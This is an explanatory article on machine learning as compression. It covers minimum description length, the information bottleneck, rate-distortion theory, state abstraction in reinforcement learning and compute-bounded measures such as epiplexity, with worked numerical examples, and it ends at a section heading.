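# Learned abstractions and compression in machine learning: why efficient representations trade robustness against learning cost

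## What does it mean to call learning a search for compact descriptions?

Machine learning is the practice of building programs that adjust themselves to data until they can predict that data, and other data of the same kind, well. One long-standing account treats this adjustment as a form of data compression. Anyone who finds a regularity in data can use it to write the data in fewer symbols. On this account, the more a program has learned, the more it can shorten its description of the data it has seen.

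Short descriptions tend to leave things out, which links compression to robustness, or how well a program keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change. A crude rule is short or easy to learn but right only in common cases, so it may fail when uncommon ones appear. An exact rule, which gives the right answer over the whole domain of a task, often lasts longer but often takes more data, a bigger program or more computing to acquire. This tendency has exceptions. The school method for adding two numbers fits in a few lines and works for every pair of numbers, whereas a table of memorised sums is far longer and covers only the sums in it.

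### Predictions as codes

Here, a model is a rule that assigns probabilities to data, and its parameters are its adjustable numbers. A model of a coin needs one parameter, the chance of heads, while Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 70 billion. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training data. Language models use the logarithmic loss, or log loss. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a word with probability 1/2, 3 bits for a word with probability 1/8, and zero for a word predicted with certainty.

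Bits also measure the length of codes, and the two uses agree. Consider a message written in 0s and 1s, with one codeword per letter and no separators. The receiver can split it correctly if no codeword is the beginning of another, which makes the code a prefix code. This restriction makes short codewords scarce. Using 0 for the letter a rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half the supply, so b and c must share the other half as 10 and 11. In general, a codeword of length L takes up a fraction 2^(−L) of the supply, and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 either, so one can turn any set of probabilities P into a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P, rounded up, and any prefix code back into a set of probabilities. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, a standard introduction from 2004,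 Grünwald ranks this correspondence as his most important observation.

Rounding each letter's code length up to a whole number of bits would waste part of a bit on every letter. Arithmetic coding avoids this by coding the whole message at once. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the actual first letter's piece, and divides that piece in the same way for the second. At the end of the message, the interval's width is the product of all the probabilities. Naming a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, which is the sum of the log losses. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) concluded that training a language model on log loss trains it as a compressor. A compressor can also generate data. They used gzip, an ordinary file-compression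 program, to complete half-finished images by favouring whichever continuation it could store in the fewest bits, and the results were noisy.

Even a predictor with the true probabilities needs an average of −Σ p log₂ p bits per outcome, which is the entropy of the source. For a fair coin, that is 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.469 bits, because each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail takes 3.322. Wrong probabilities always increase the average code length, and a learner can remove only that excess.

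### Charging for the model

Low log loss on the training data does not show that anything general has been learned. A program can reach it by memorisation, storing answers to individual examples instead of a rule that yields them. Grünwald's illustration is a set of n points on a graph: some polynomial of degree n − 1 runs exactly through all of them, and it usually predicts new points from the same source very badly. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, deals with this by charging for the model as well. In its simplest version, the two-part code, the sender transmits a model H and then the data x, encoded with the help of H:

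L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

The description length is the sum of L(H), the number of bits needed to state the model, and the model's log loss on the data.

If 1,000 tosses of the 90% coin give 900 heads, writing them out literally takes 1,000 bits. A code built for that coin takes 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322, or about 469 bits, but the receiver also needs to know the bias. Naming one of the 1,001 possible counts of heads would take about 10 bits. Most of that precision is useless, because stating the bias as 0.91 instead of 0.90 lengthens the encoded tosses by less than one bit. Grünwald reports that, with sensibly coarse values, k parameters can be stated in about (k/2) log₂ n bits for n observations, plus a small constant. For one parameter and 1,000 tosses, this is about 5 bits.

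| Rule sent first | Bits for the rule | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The coin has a stated bias | about 5 | about 469 | about 474 |
| The chance of heads depends on the previous toss | about 10 | just under 469 | about 479 |
| The sequence itself, memorised | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |

Memorising the data saves no bits, because it only moves the same thousand bits from one column to the other. The rule with two probabilities of heads fits slightly better than the rule with one because it picks up accidents in the data, as richer rules generally do. Its extra 5 bits would be worthwhile only if the tosses depended on one another.

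### From shortest programs to language models

The idea began in a more ambitious form in 1964, when Ray Solomonoff proposed that the ultimate model of a sequence is the shortest computer program that prints it. Mathematicians call the length of that program the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at it independently. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Although the digits of π look random, their complexity is low because a short program prints them. Switching programming languages changes a sequence's complexity by at most a constant, however long the sequence is.

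Grünwald gives two reasons why searching for the shortest program that outputs the data is impractical. No program can find the shortest program for every sequence, and with small data sets the supposedly harmless constant difference in length between programming languages may determine the result. The shortest program may also take an absurdly long time to run, which is why Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit running time in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Chris Wallace and his co-workers, starting in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen, who published the first paper on MDL in 1978, instead used narrower description languages, such as polynomials with coefficients of a stated precision, in which description lengths can be calculated. Any such language will fail to compress some regular sequences.

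Rissanen paired the method with a radical philosophy, refusing to assume that data come from any true distribution and treating noise as whatever bits the model does not account for. That leaves little room for fidelity, the closeness of a learned model to the process that produced its data. Grünwald takes a milder position and keeps fidelity as a check. He reasons that if a method cannot find the true model in the idealised case where one of the candidates is true, it should not be trusted in other cases.

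Later work applied the idea to neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple numerical units. Delétang and colleagues tested large language models as compressors. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) then brought Solomonoff's generality back to two-part codes by proving that some of them are universal, provided the class of models can express any computation. At their minimum, universal codes compress any data set as well as any other two-part code could, up to a constant. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, treating compression as a universal principle of learning and interpreting deep networks as procedures that shorten a code layer by layer. This research programme is contested.

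### Why the size of the network counts

Delétang and colleagues also showed why the first term of the two-part code, the length of the model, matters. Chinchilla compressed 1 GB of Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for gzip. But the receiver needs Chinchilla to decode the text, and at two bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 GB. With the weights included, the compressed version was 14,008% of the original size. At the same compression rate, Chinchilla would overtake gzip only after about 580 GB of text. A network of 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same text, reached 17.7% with its weights counted, so it gives a better description of that gigabyte. For each data set size they tried, there was a number of parameters beyond which a larger model added more to the total length than its better fit saved.

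Counting bytes on disk is a harsh way to measure L(H). In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the prequential code instead. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on an untrained network, a training procedure and the inputs, so only the labels remain to be sent. The sender encodes the first batch of labels with the untrained network. Both sides then train on that batch, and the sender encodes the next one with the improved network. The receiver ends up with the finished network without being sent any weights. The message is longer than it would have been if the finished network had been available from the start, and this surplus, called the regret, replaces L(H). On two standard collections of small images, Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.9 or higher between the regret and the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network performs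 on new examples than on training examples. A correlation on two image collections is modest evidence, and they acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether any preference for simplicity explains why very large networks generalise.

Counting parameters can also mislead. Grünwald recounts a comparison of two psychophysical laws, each with two free parameters, that relate, for instance, perceived brightness to the intensity of a light. Researchers generated many samples of four points from one of them, Fechner's law, and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law, the wrong one, fitted better in 67% of the trials because its curves can match more patterns. The refined versions of MDL penalize that flexibility directly.

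### Two things called compression

So far, compression has meant using a model to describe data briefly without losing any of it. Researchers also use the word for discarding detail inside a model. A representation is the internal state that encodes an input, such as the activity in one layer of a network when it processes a photograph. An abstraction is a representation that drops some detail and keeps what a range of tasks needs. If X is the input and Z the representation, the mutual information I(X;Z) measures how many bits of information Z carries about X. A low value means that the layer has discarded most of the information in the photograph. The information bottleneck method uses compression in this second sense, weighing the loss of detail against what Z retains about the right answer.

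The length of a model's description does not determine how much information it keeps about its input. A program that copies its input has a one-line description and discards nothing. A network that has memorised the labels of a million photographs might pass on only the label, at most 3.3 bits if there are ten labels, while its weights store a million separate answers. Yang and colleagues cite a similar construction by Hafez-Kolahi and others, in which an encoder memorises its training set but still counts as compressive under the information bottleneck. The known fix adds a term for how much the encoder depends on the training data, and Yang and colleagues prove that the description length of the weights puts an upper bound on this term. They conclude that a network whose weights have a short code is also compressive in the bottleneck's sense. This seems too strong, because their inequality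 limits only the added term, and the copying program keeps every bit of its input despite its short description.

### What learning costs, and what robustness means

Learning cost can mean the data, the parameters or the computation a learner needs. For the usual kind of language model, Finzi and colleagues use the rule of thumb that training a network of N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must therefore be trained on less data. None of these three quantities is the same as description length. A pseudorandom generator, the kind of program that produces keys for encryption, can be very short, yet no learner with a realistic amount of computing could work out its rule from the output.

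Robustness can mean that a system still performs well when someone perturbs its inputs, for example by adding noise to a photograph or altering a few pixels to cause a mistake. It can also mean that the system still performs well when the distribution of inputs changes, as when photographs come from another country or a different camera, and a system may have one kind of robustness without the other.

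A code built for one distribution can waste bits when the distribution changes. Suppose someone swaps the 90% coin for a fair one and the sender keeps the old code. Heads still take 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, but tails now make up half the tosses, so a thousand tosses take about 1,737 bits. A code that assumed a fair coin would have used 1,000. Delétang and colleagues saw something similar in three small networks trained only on Wikipedia. The largest was the best at compressing text and the worst on images and recorded speech, which it inflated to more than twice their original size. So a closer fit to one source does not by itself give robustness to a change of source. Chinchilla, trained mainly on text but on far more of it, shrank the same images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, according to the table of results (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). Its advantage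 might come from the broader data or from the extra parameters, since it differs from the small networks in both.

### Is the view empty?

A sceptic may object that the whole account is a play on words, because if every predictor is a compressor, saying that successful learners compress only means that they predict. This is correct for log loss, where the equivalence is mathematical and no experiment could count for or against it.

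Grünwald requires the code to be fixed before the data are seen, because afterwards one can devise a code that writes any data set as a single 1. A code chosen beforehand can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on tosses of a fair coin is below one in a million. The 526 bits saved on the thousand tosses are therefore overwhelming evidence of a regularity. The code for models must also stay fixed as the amount of data grows. Otherwise one could always reserve short codes for memorised sequences, and the method would overfit however much data arrived. Different fixed codes can still favour different models on small samples. Talk of "simplicity" with no stated code or class of models remains open to the sceptic's charge that it is empty.

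Once the code is stated, the first term does make predictions. Consider a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. At 1,000 tosses, knowing the bias saves about 0.3 bits but stating it takes 5, so the shortest description treats the coin as fair. The saving grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the bits needed to state the bias grow only with the logarithm of that number, so from roughly 25,000 tosses on, the shortest description includes the bias. Grünwald gives a richer example, in which the data follow an exponential curve and the learner can fit them only with polynomials. MDL picks a low degree at first and higher degrees as the sample grows, getting closer to the curve without ever matching it exactly. He uses this to answer the objection that simple models are no good in a complex world, since preferring them on small samples is a strategy and doesn't require believing that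 the world is simple. It also gives a prediction that can be tested on real learners, that they will switch from crude rules to more exact ones as data accumulate.

The other prediction concerns a learner whose L(H) cannot exceed some limit. Suppose that each regularity takes 100 bits to store and saves 10 bits whenever it applies. Any regularity that applies more than ten times is worth storing if there is space. When space is short, one that applies a thousand times should displace one that applies twenty times, even though storing either would shorten the total description. Errors should then be concentrated in rare cases while average performance stays high, a pattern one could not infer just from knowing that the learner predicts well. All this holds for an ideal learner that minimises the whole sum. The log loss used to train language models does not include L(H), as Delétang and colleagues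 point out, so only experiments can settle whether trained networks behave as if it did.

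## How much detail is worth keeping?

A transcript of a speech takes up far less space than a recording and keeps all the words, but it can't be used to identify the speaker by voice. This compression is lossy because the recording can't be reconstructed from the transcript. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) used speech to argue that finding a good summary is a well-posed problem only once the summary's purpose is stated.

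### The cheapest code for a given error

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, gives the shortest possible length of a lossy code. The rate is I(X;Z), the bits that a representation Z keeps about its input X. The distortion is the loss caused by what Z drops, measured for a stated purpose. An encoder is any rule, possibly a random one, that turns inputs into representations. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate of any encoder whose average distortion stays within a limit D:

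R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encoders with average distortion ≤ D

Suppose a representation stores a long run of fair coin tosses, and let the distortion D be the share of tosses that the receiver gets wrong. Once the receiver has a guess at a toss, the only remaining uncertainty is whether that guess is wrong, which happens with probability D. This leaves at most h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) bits of uncertainty per toss. Since each toss carries 1 bit, the representation must keep at least 1 − h(D) bits per toss. Codes for long blocks of tosses can come arbitrarily close to this limit, so R(D) = 1 − h(D) for D between 0 and 1/2. Since h(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, accepting 11% errors halves the number of bits.

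Leaving out every second toss would also halve the bits, but the receiver would have to guess the missing tosses and get 25% of all tosses wrong. Coding tosses in groups works better. Suppose the sender transmits only the majority value of each group of three, and the receiver writes it down three times. Two of the eight possible groups come back intact and six with one error. This code also gets 25% of the tosses wrong, but it uses a third of a bit per toss instead of half. Codes for larger groups can use even fewer bits, down to the limit of 0.19 per toss.

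| Share of tosses wrong | Fewest bits per toss | Bits per toss if the sender omits some and the receiver guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last few errors take the most bits to remove. Cutting errors from 50% to 49% takes about 0.0003 bits per toss, while cutting them from 1% to zero takes 0.08, some 280 times as many. R(D) measures only the bit rate and leaves out the data and computation that a learner would need to find the code.

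Tishby and colleagues object that the theory requires choosing a distortion measure first, and that this choice already determines which features matter. Counting wrong tosses, for example, treats every toss as equally important. For recorded speech, nobody knows the right measure, because it depends on the listener's auditory system and on the sounds the listener grew up with.

### Letting the task define the loss

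Their solution was to replace the distortion with a second variable, Y, that someone wants to predict from X. For a recording, Y might be the words or the speaker's identity. The information bottleneck method looks for the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The first term is the rate, and the second rewards information that Z retains about Y. Each bit about Y offsets β bits of rate, so larger values of β favor more detailed encoders. Because Z depends on Y only through X, it cannot hold more information about Y than about X. Mapping every input to the same codeword is therefore optimal for every β from 0 to 1.

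In the information bottleneck, the distortion measure follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to choose one. The loss from replacing an input x with its codeword z is the number of extra bits needed to encode Y when predictions are based on z instead of x. On average this equals I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z), so the bottleneck measures loss in the same units as the log loss of a language model. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that researchers worked out the connection to log loss only after the method appeared.

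The best possible trade-offs form a curve when the largest achievable I(Y;Z) is plotted against the rate. If an encoder falls below the curve, another could predict Y better at the same rate. An encoder on the curve can't be improved on without using more bits, and the curve never steepens, so each further bit adds at most as much information about Y as the one before. Researchers dispute whether training moves the layers of real networks towards this curve. The theory assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, but a learner has only a sample from it.

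### Two bits and one task

Let the input X consist of two independent fair bits, and let the task need only the first.

| What Z keeps | Rate, I(X;Z) | Information about the first bit | Bottleneck objective | Information about the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0 |
| The second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 1 |

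For any β above 1, the best code keeps the first bit and drops the second. Keeping both is one bit worse, however large β is, because the second bit adds to the rate but does not improve the prediction.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that something similar happens whenever the input fully determines Y, as when every photograph has one correct label. The curve then rises in a straight line until Z holds all the information in Y, after which it stays flat. The code at the corner is optimal for every β above 1, so varying β does not trace out the trade-off. (They attach β to the other term, which inverts its scale.) Codes on the sloping part can be trivial. An encoder that transmits the first bit half the time and a blank otherwise keeps half a bit about X and half a bit about Y, so it lies on the curve, but it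 is hardly a useful abstraction. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that a representation can be optimal in the bottleneck's sense without being interesting or useful, and they prove that nearly deterministic tasks behave almost the same way.

Suppose the task changes and needs the second bit, while the inputs keep the same distribution. A learner with both bits can still answer every question correctly, but one with only the first bit is right half the time, no better than guessing. Further training on top of Z won't help, because Z doesn't contain the second bit. The same happens if the new task is to tell whether the two bits are equal, since the first bit alone gives no information about that. In general, the loss on a new target Y′ is I(X;Y′) − I(Z;Y′) bits, provided the learner makes the best possible use of Z. Dropping detail reduces robustness to a change of task exactly when this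 difference is above zero.

When such changes are expected, the learner can allow for them by averaging the information term over both tasks. If the second task occurs with probability q and the first occurs the rest of the time, the second bit is worth keeping whenever βq exceeds 1. At β = 5, it is worth keeping if the second task occurs more than a fifth of the time.

If the second bit is noise on which no task will ever depend, dropping it does not hurt performance on any task. It also makes the learner more robust to perturbed inputs, because flipping the second bit cannot alter a representation that does not contain it. The learner also needs less data. If it fills in a table with one answer per codeword, it needs two entries under the one-bit code and four under the two-bit code, and each additional noise bit doubles the table. With random examples, seeing every entry at least once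 takes 3 examples on average under the one-bit code and about 8.3 under the two-bit code.

### Merging situations when actions have consequences

Tables of this sort quickly become unmanageable in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value at a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking it now and following the policy afterwards. For a robot that sorts objects, the number of states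 grows exponentially with the number of objects, so researchers use state abstraction, which groups states and treats each group as one state.

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman set out a common framework for five kinds of exact merging, in which states must agree perfectly on some quantity, such as the Q-values of the best policy. Merging on those Q-values loses no value at all. But as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out, often no two states agree perfectly, and checking whether they do may require solving the very problem that the abstraction should simplify. They therefore merge states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent solves the merged problem perfectly and applies the resulting policy to the original one, then at every state

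value lost ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof first shows that Q-values in the merged problem are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent comparing two actions might overrate one and underrate the other by that amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. If the agent repeats such mistakes at every future step, summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10 and the bound is 200ε, so merged states must agree to within 0.05, or 0.5% of the full range. At γ = 0.99, they must agree to within 0.005% of the range. The guarantee therefore allows very little merging when an agent plans far ahead, though the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

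The condition also depends on the optimal Q-values, which an agent does not know until it has solved the problem. Abel and colleagues offer an alternative that merges states with similar rewards and similar chances of reaching each other state. An agent could estimate these without knowing the best policy, but the guarantee is far weaker because the bound grows with the number of states. For 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.8 million times ε, so it is useful only if the estimates for merged states agree to within about six millionths.

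Merging states by their Q-values works for only one set of rewards, because two states that are interchangeable for one goal may differ completely for another. *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019), a review of work on people and machines, describes abstractions that ignore reward and group states by how easily an agent can get from one to another. In its example, a camper is in a forest divided by a river, and the places west of the river form one group and the places east of it another. This grouping helps the camper get back to the tent, and it would still help if the camper were heading somewhere else across the river. Ho and colleagues consider such abstractions especially efficient when rewards change.

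The camper in their example also has to decide how well to learn the way to a bridge. Learning every tree, rock and shortcut yields the fastest route but takes many mornings. Walking to the river and following it to the bridge is a longer walk but takes much less learning. Which is better depends on how much time the camper has to learn. The size of the merged groups sets this trade-off between learning time and the quality of the solution.

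### When to switch to a finer abstraction

How should an agent turn that dial while it is learning? Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, derives a rule from a bound on how far the agent's estimated values are from the true optimal ones:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the coarse problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the coarse problem differs from the real one. If γ is 0.9, the learning error is 0.5 and the abstraction error is 0.1, then the bound is 6, and practice on the coarse problem can lower it only to 1. Rosas therefore proposes that an agent start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. Under the minimum description length principle, by contrast, the time to refine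 depends on the amount of data.

Rosas builds the abstractions with a rate-distortion objective in which a single parameter controls the resolution. The distortion between two state-action pairs depends on how much they differ in reward and in where they lead. In three standard small problems, the method found optimal policies while keeping only a fraction of the state-action pairs, measured as an effective number. It kept 32% in Four Rooms, a navigation problem; 16% in Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off passengers; and 13% in DoorKey, where it must fetch a key before it can open a door. The best exact merging kept 95%, 33% and 20%, respectively. Exact merging keeps more detail than an optimal policy needs because it preserves the value of every action, not just which action is best. The two-bit example suggests that the additional compression would make these abstractions fragile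 if the rewards changed.

Detail was harder to discard in some tasks than in others. In Taxi, coarse abstractions performed badly, and performance improved only when the rate was relatively high. In another test, the agent had to keep a ring of computers running by rebooting those that failed. As Rosas added computers, the share of the detail needed for 99% of the best return fell, apparently because failures spread only between neighbours. All these problems are small enough to write out as tables, and Rosas leaves learning from sampled experience to later work. The experiments therefore show how little detail good control can require, but not yet that an agent would need less data to learn such control.

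### A price on every bit

Abstraction can also arise without anyone designing it. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, start from a decision-maker who observes the state of the world W, chooses an action A and has limited capacity to process information. They assume that it maximises

average utility − (1/β) I(W;A)

Utility measures how good an outcome is, and 1/β is the penalty, in units of utility, for each bit of information used. Treating utility as negative distortion gives the rate-distortion problem again. With no penalty, the decision-maker picks the best action for each state. With an infinite penalty, it acts the same way in all states. Between these extremes, it responds alike to states that call for similar actions.

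Their example is a shop that recommends an item based on what a customer has just bought. The 13 possible purchases fall into four categories, which belong to two broader groups. Recommending the ideal companion item, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3 units of utility. The best-seller of the right category is worth 2.2, and the best-seller of the right broad group is worth 1.6. If all purchases are equally likely and a recommendation from the wrong group is worth nothing, the arithmetic for four simple policies is as follows.

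| Recommendation | Bits used | Average utility | Best of the four when a bit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal item for each purchase | 3.70 | 3 | less than 0.47 |
| Best-seller of the category | 1.99 | 2.2 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| Best-seller of the broad group | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| The same item for everyone | 0 | 0.86 | more than 0.74 |

Whether the categories are useful depends on how heavily information processing is penalized, even when the shop and its customers stay the same. Genewein and colleagues call the coarser actions more robust, by which they mean that the actions work reasonably well in many states. A shop that recommends by category is also somewhat robust to perturbed inputs, because its recommendation stays the same if it mistakes a laptop for a monitor. Coarse responses can increase this second kind of robustness while lowering the best achievable performance.

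Genewein and colleagues relate mutual information to the computation a decision requires, using a model in which a decision-maker draws candidate actions from its usual habits until one passes a test. The number of draws needed grows at least exponentially with the number of bits. In the shop example, it would take about 13 draws to find the ideal item, 4 to find the category's best-seller and 2 to find the broad group's best-seller. These draws only cover making a decision once the policy is in place. Working out the policy takes further computation, and the standard algorithm for it evaluates the utility of every action in every state. As with merging by Q-values, finding the simpler representation can take more computation than the representation later saves.

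### Choosing abstractions for tasks still to come

All these methods need a statement of which tasks matter, and people rarely have one. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested whether people choose abstractions that suit the tasks they have already done or the ones they expect. Participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and operations such as adding, inverting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later. A helper compresses a set of solutions by its size times the number of solutions that contain it.

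The study had two experiments with 30 people each. In the first, every new pattern extended an earlier one, so helpers that compressed past solutions also suited future ones. In the second, patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and the shortest way to build any pattern was from that component, not from another pattern in the group. A program that saved only finished patterns completed the first sequence but failed from the ninth pattern onward in the second.

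The study mainly compared participants with an algorithm that chose the helpers that best compressed the solutions so far. In the first experiment, the participants' and the algorithm's helpers both compressed the whole sequence, including later patterns, almost as well as helpers chosen with hindsight. In the second, only the participants' helpers came that close. The language model GPT-5.2, set to a low level of reasoning, did worse than people in both experiments, even when it could see all the earlier tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people compress with future tasks in mind.

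The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers did not build a model that predicts upcoming tasks and chooses helpers accordingly, so they infer foresight because the alternatives they tried failed. They also pooled the participants and analysed the helpers people created most often, which filters out individual mistakes and may make the group look more far-sighted than a typical member. The result comes from a single kind of visual puzzle.

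Choosing helpers is hard even for a known set of tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the one helper that saves the most is NP-complete, even when every program is a flat list of symbols. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a manageable time as the cases get larger, so a learner may fail to find the best abstraction even when its data contains all the information it needs.

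## What can a learner with limited computation find in data?

What a learner can find in the output of a pseudorandom generator depends on how much computation it can do. The generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. One practical design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... using the seed as the key. Only the seed is uncertain, so the string's Shannon entropy is at most k bits, however long the string is. An observer with unlimited time could try the 2^k possible seeds until one reproduced the bits seen so far, then predict every remaining bit. With a 256-bit seed, that means trying up to about 10^77 seeds.

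By definition, no polynomial-time program can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin, so none can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. If they do, a string with only k bits of entropy can look like n random bits, with n larger than k, to every polynomial-time program.

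### Separating structure from noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues built this dependence on the observer into a pair of definitions. They start from the two-part code and let only fast models compete. They fix a time limit T and admit every program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any given string and also draw a random string from its own distribution. For each program, they add its length |P| to the average number of bits it needs to encode the data X. They then pick the program with the lowest total:

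P* = the program running in time T that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The two parts of that lowest total get separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with a given compute budget could use, and time-bounded entropy measures the noise that remains. For n coin tosses, the best program is a short one that gives every string the same probability, so epiplexity is close to zero and time-bounded entropy is about n. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are close to zero.

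Pseudorandom output gets almost the same scores as coin tosses. If ε is the negligible margin by which a fast test can succeed and c is a constant, then

H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε

for every polynomial time limit. The proof shows that a good compressor would also detect the generator. At most one coin-toss string in 2^t can have a code that is t or more bits shorter than n. If a fast program regularly gave the generator's output such short codes, checking the code length would be a fast test for that output, and by definition no such test exists. Time-bounded entropy must therefore be close to n. Writing the string out literally already achieves a total of n + c, which leaves almost no bits for the model.

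Sophistication, an older measure that Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, also separates structure from noise. A string's sophistication is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member, but this definition ignores running time.

### When the exact rule is short but too slow

In Conway's Game of Life, an observer can know the exact rule and still lack the time to predict the board with it. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. With unlimited time, an observer could use this rule to predict any later step from the current board. But applying it to a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for a million steps takes a trillion cell updates.

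A learner without enough computation to simulate every step of the Game of Life has to look for shortcuts. Some patterns, such as blocks, never change, while others repeat in a cycle. A glider, made of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a single division gives its position after a million steps if nothing gets in its way. Forecasting a crowded board takes a catalogue of such objects, with their speeds and the results of their collisions. The catalogue is much longer than the rule and gives only approximate forecasts, whereas the rule is exact, but the learner has enough computation to use the catalogue.

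Finzi and colleagues expect the number of objects worth knowing to increase with the size of the board. The limited learner's best model would then keep getting longer, even though the exact rule stays the same length. They have not proved this for the Game of Life and think a proof would be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the objects.

In chess, too, a short program can play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network of tens of millions of parameters to play extremely well with a feasible amount of computation. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, so almost all of what the network stores came from computation, not from outside data.

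### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method takes the length of the prequential code and subtracts the bits that the finished network would need for the same data. The remainder, the regret, serves as the estimate for the network alone:

epiplexity ≈ sum over batches of (loss when the batch first arrived − loss under the final network)

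This is the area on a graph between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network is trained on a million tokens, with an average loss of 5 bits per token over the first 100,000 and 3 bits from then on. The loss starts 2 bits above its final level and stays there on average for 100,000 tokens, so the estimate is 200,000 bits of structure, along with 3 bits of noise per token. The loss would never fall on coin tosses and would fall almost at once on a repeating string, so the estimate of structure would be close to zero for both. The full procedure tries many network sizes and training lengths, keeps the combinations for which training and use together fit the compute budget, and picks the one that gives the shortest total description.

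The subtraction is a heuristic. Either code length may be longer than necessary, so their difference is not a guaranteed upper bound. The argument also does not show that a program of the estimated length could run within the time limit.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method that produces an actual code for the network. A student network generates numbered candidates for its own next training batch, and a teacher network, usually one that is learning from real data, selects one. The receiver can generate the same candidates from the same student and random seed, so the sender transmits only the selected number. This takes few bits when teacher and student nearly agree, because an early candidate is usually suitable, so the message grows mainly when the teacher has learned something the student has not. The receiver can rebuild the student without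 access to the teacher or the real data. Measuring the code's length takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two methods ranked data sets similarly.

### The same kind of rule, different amounts of structure

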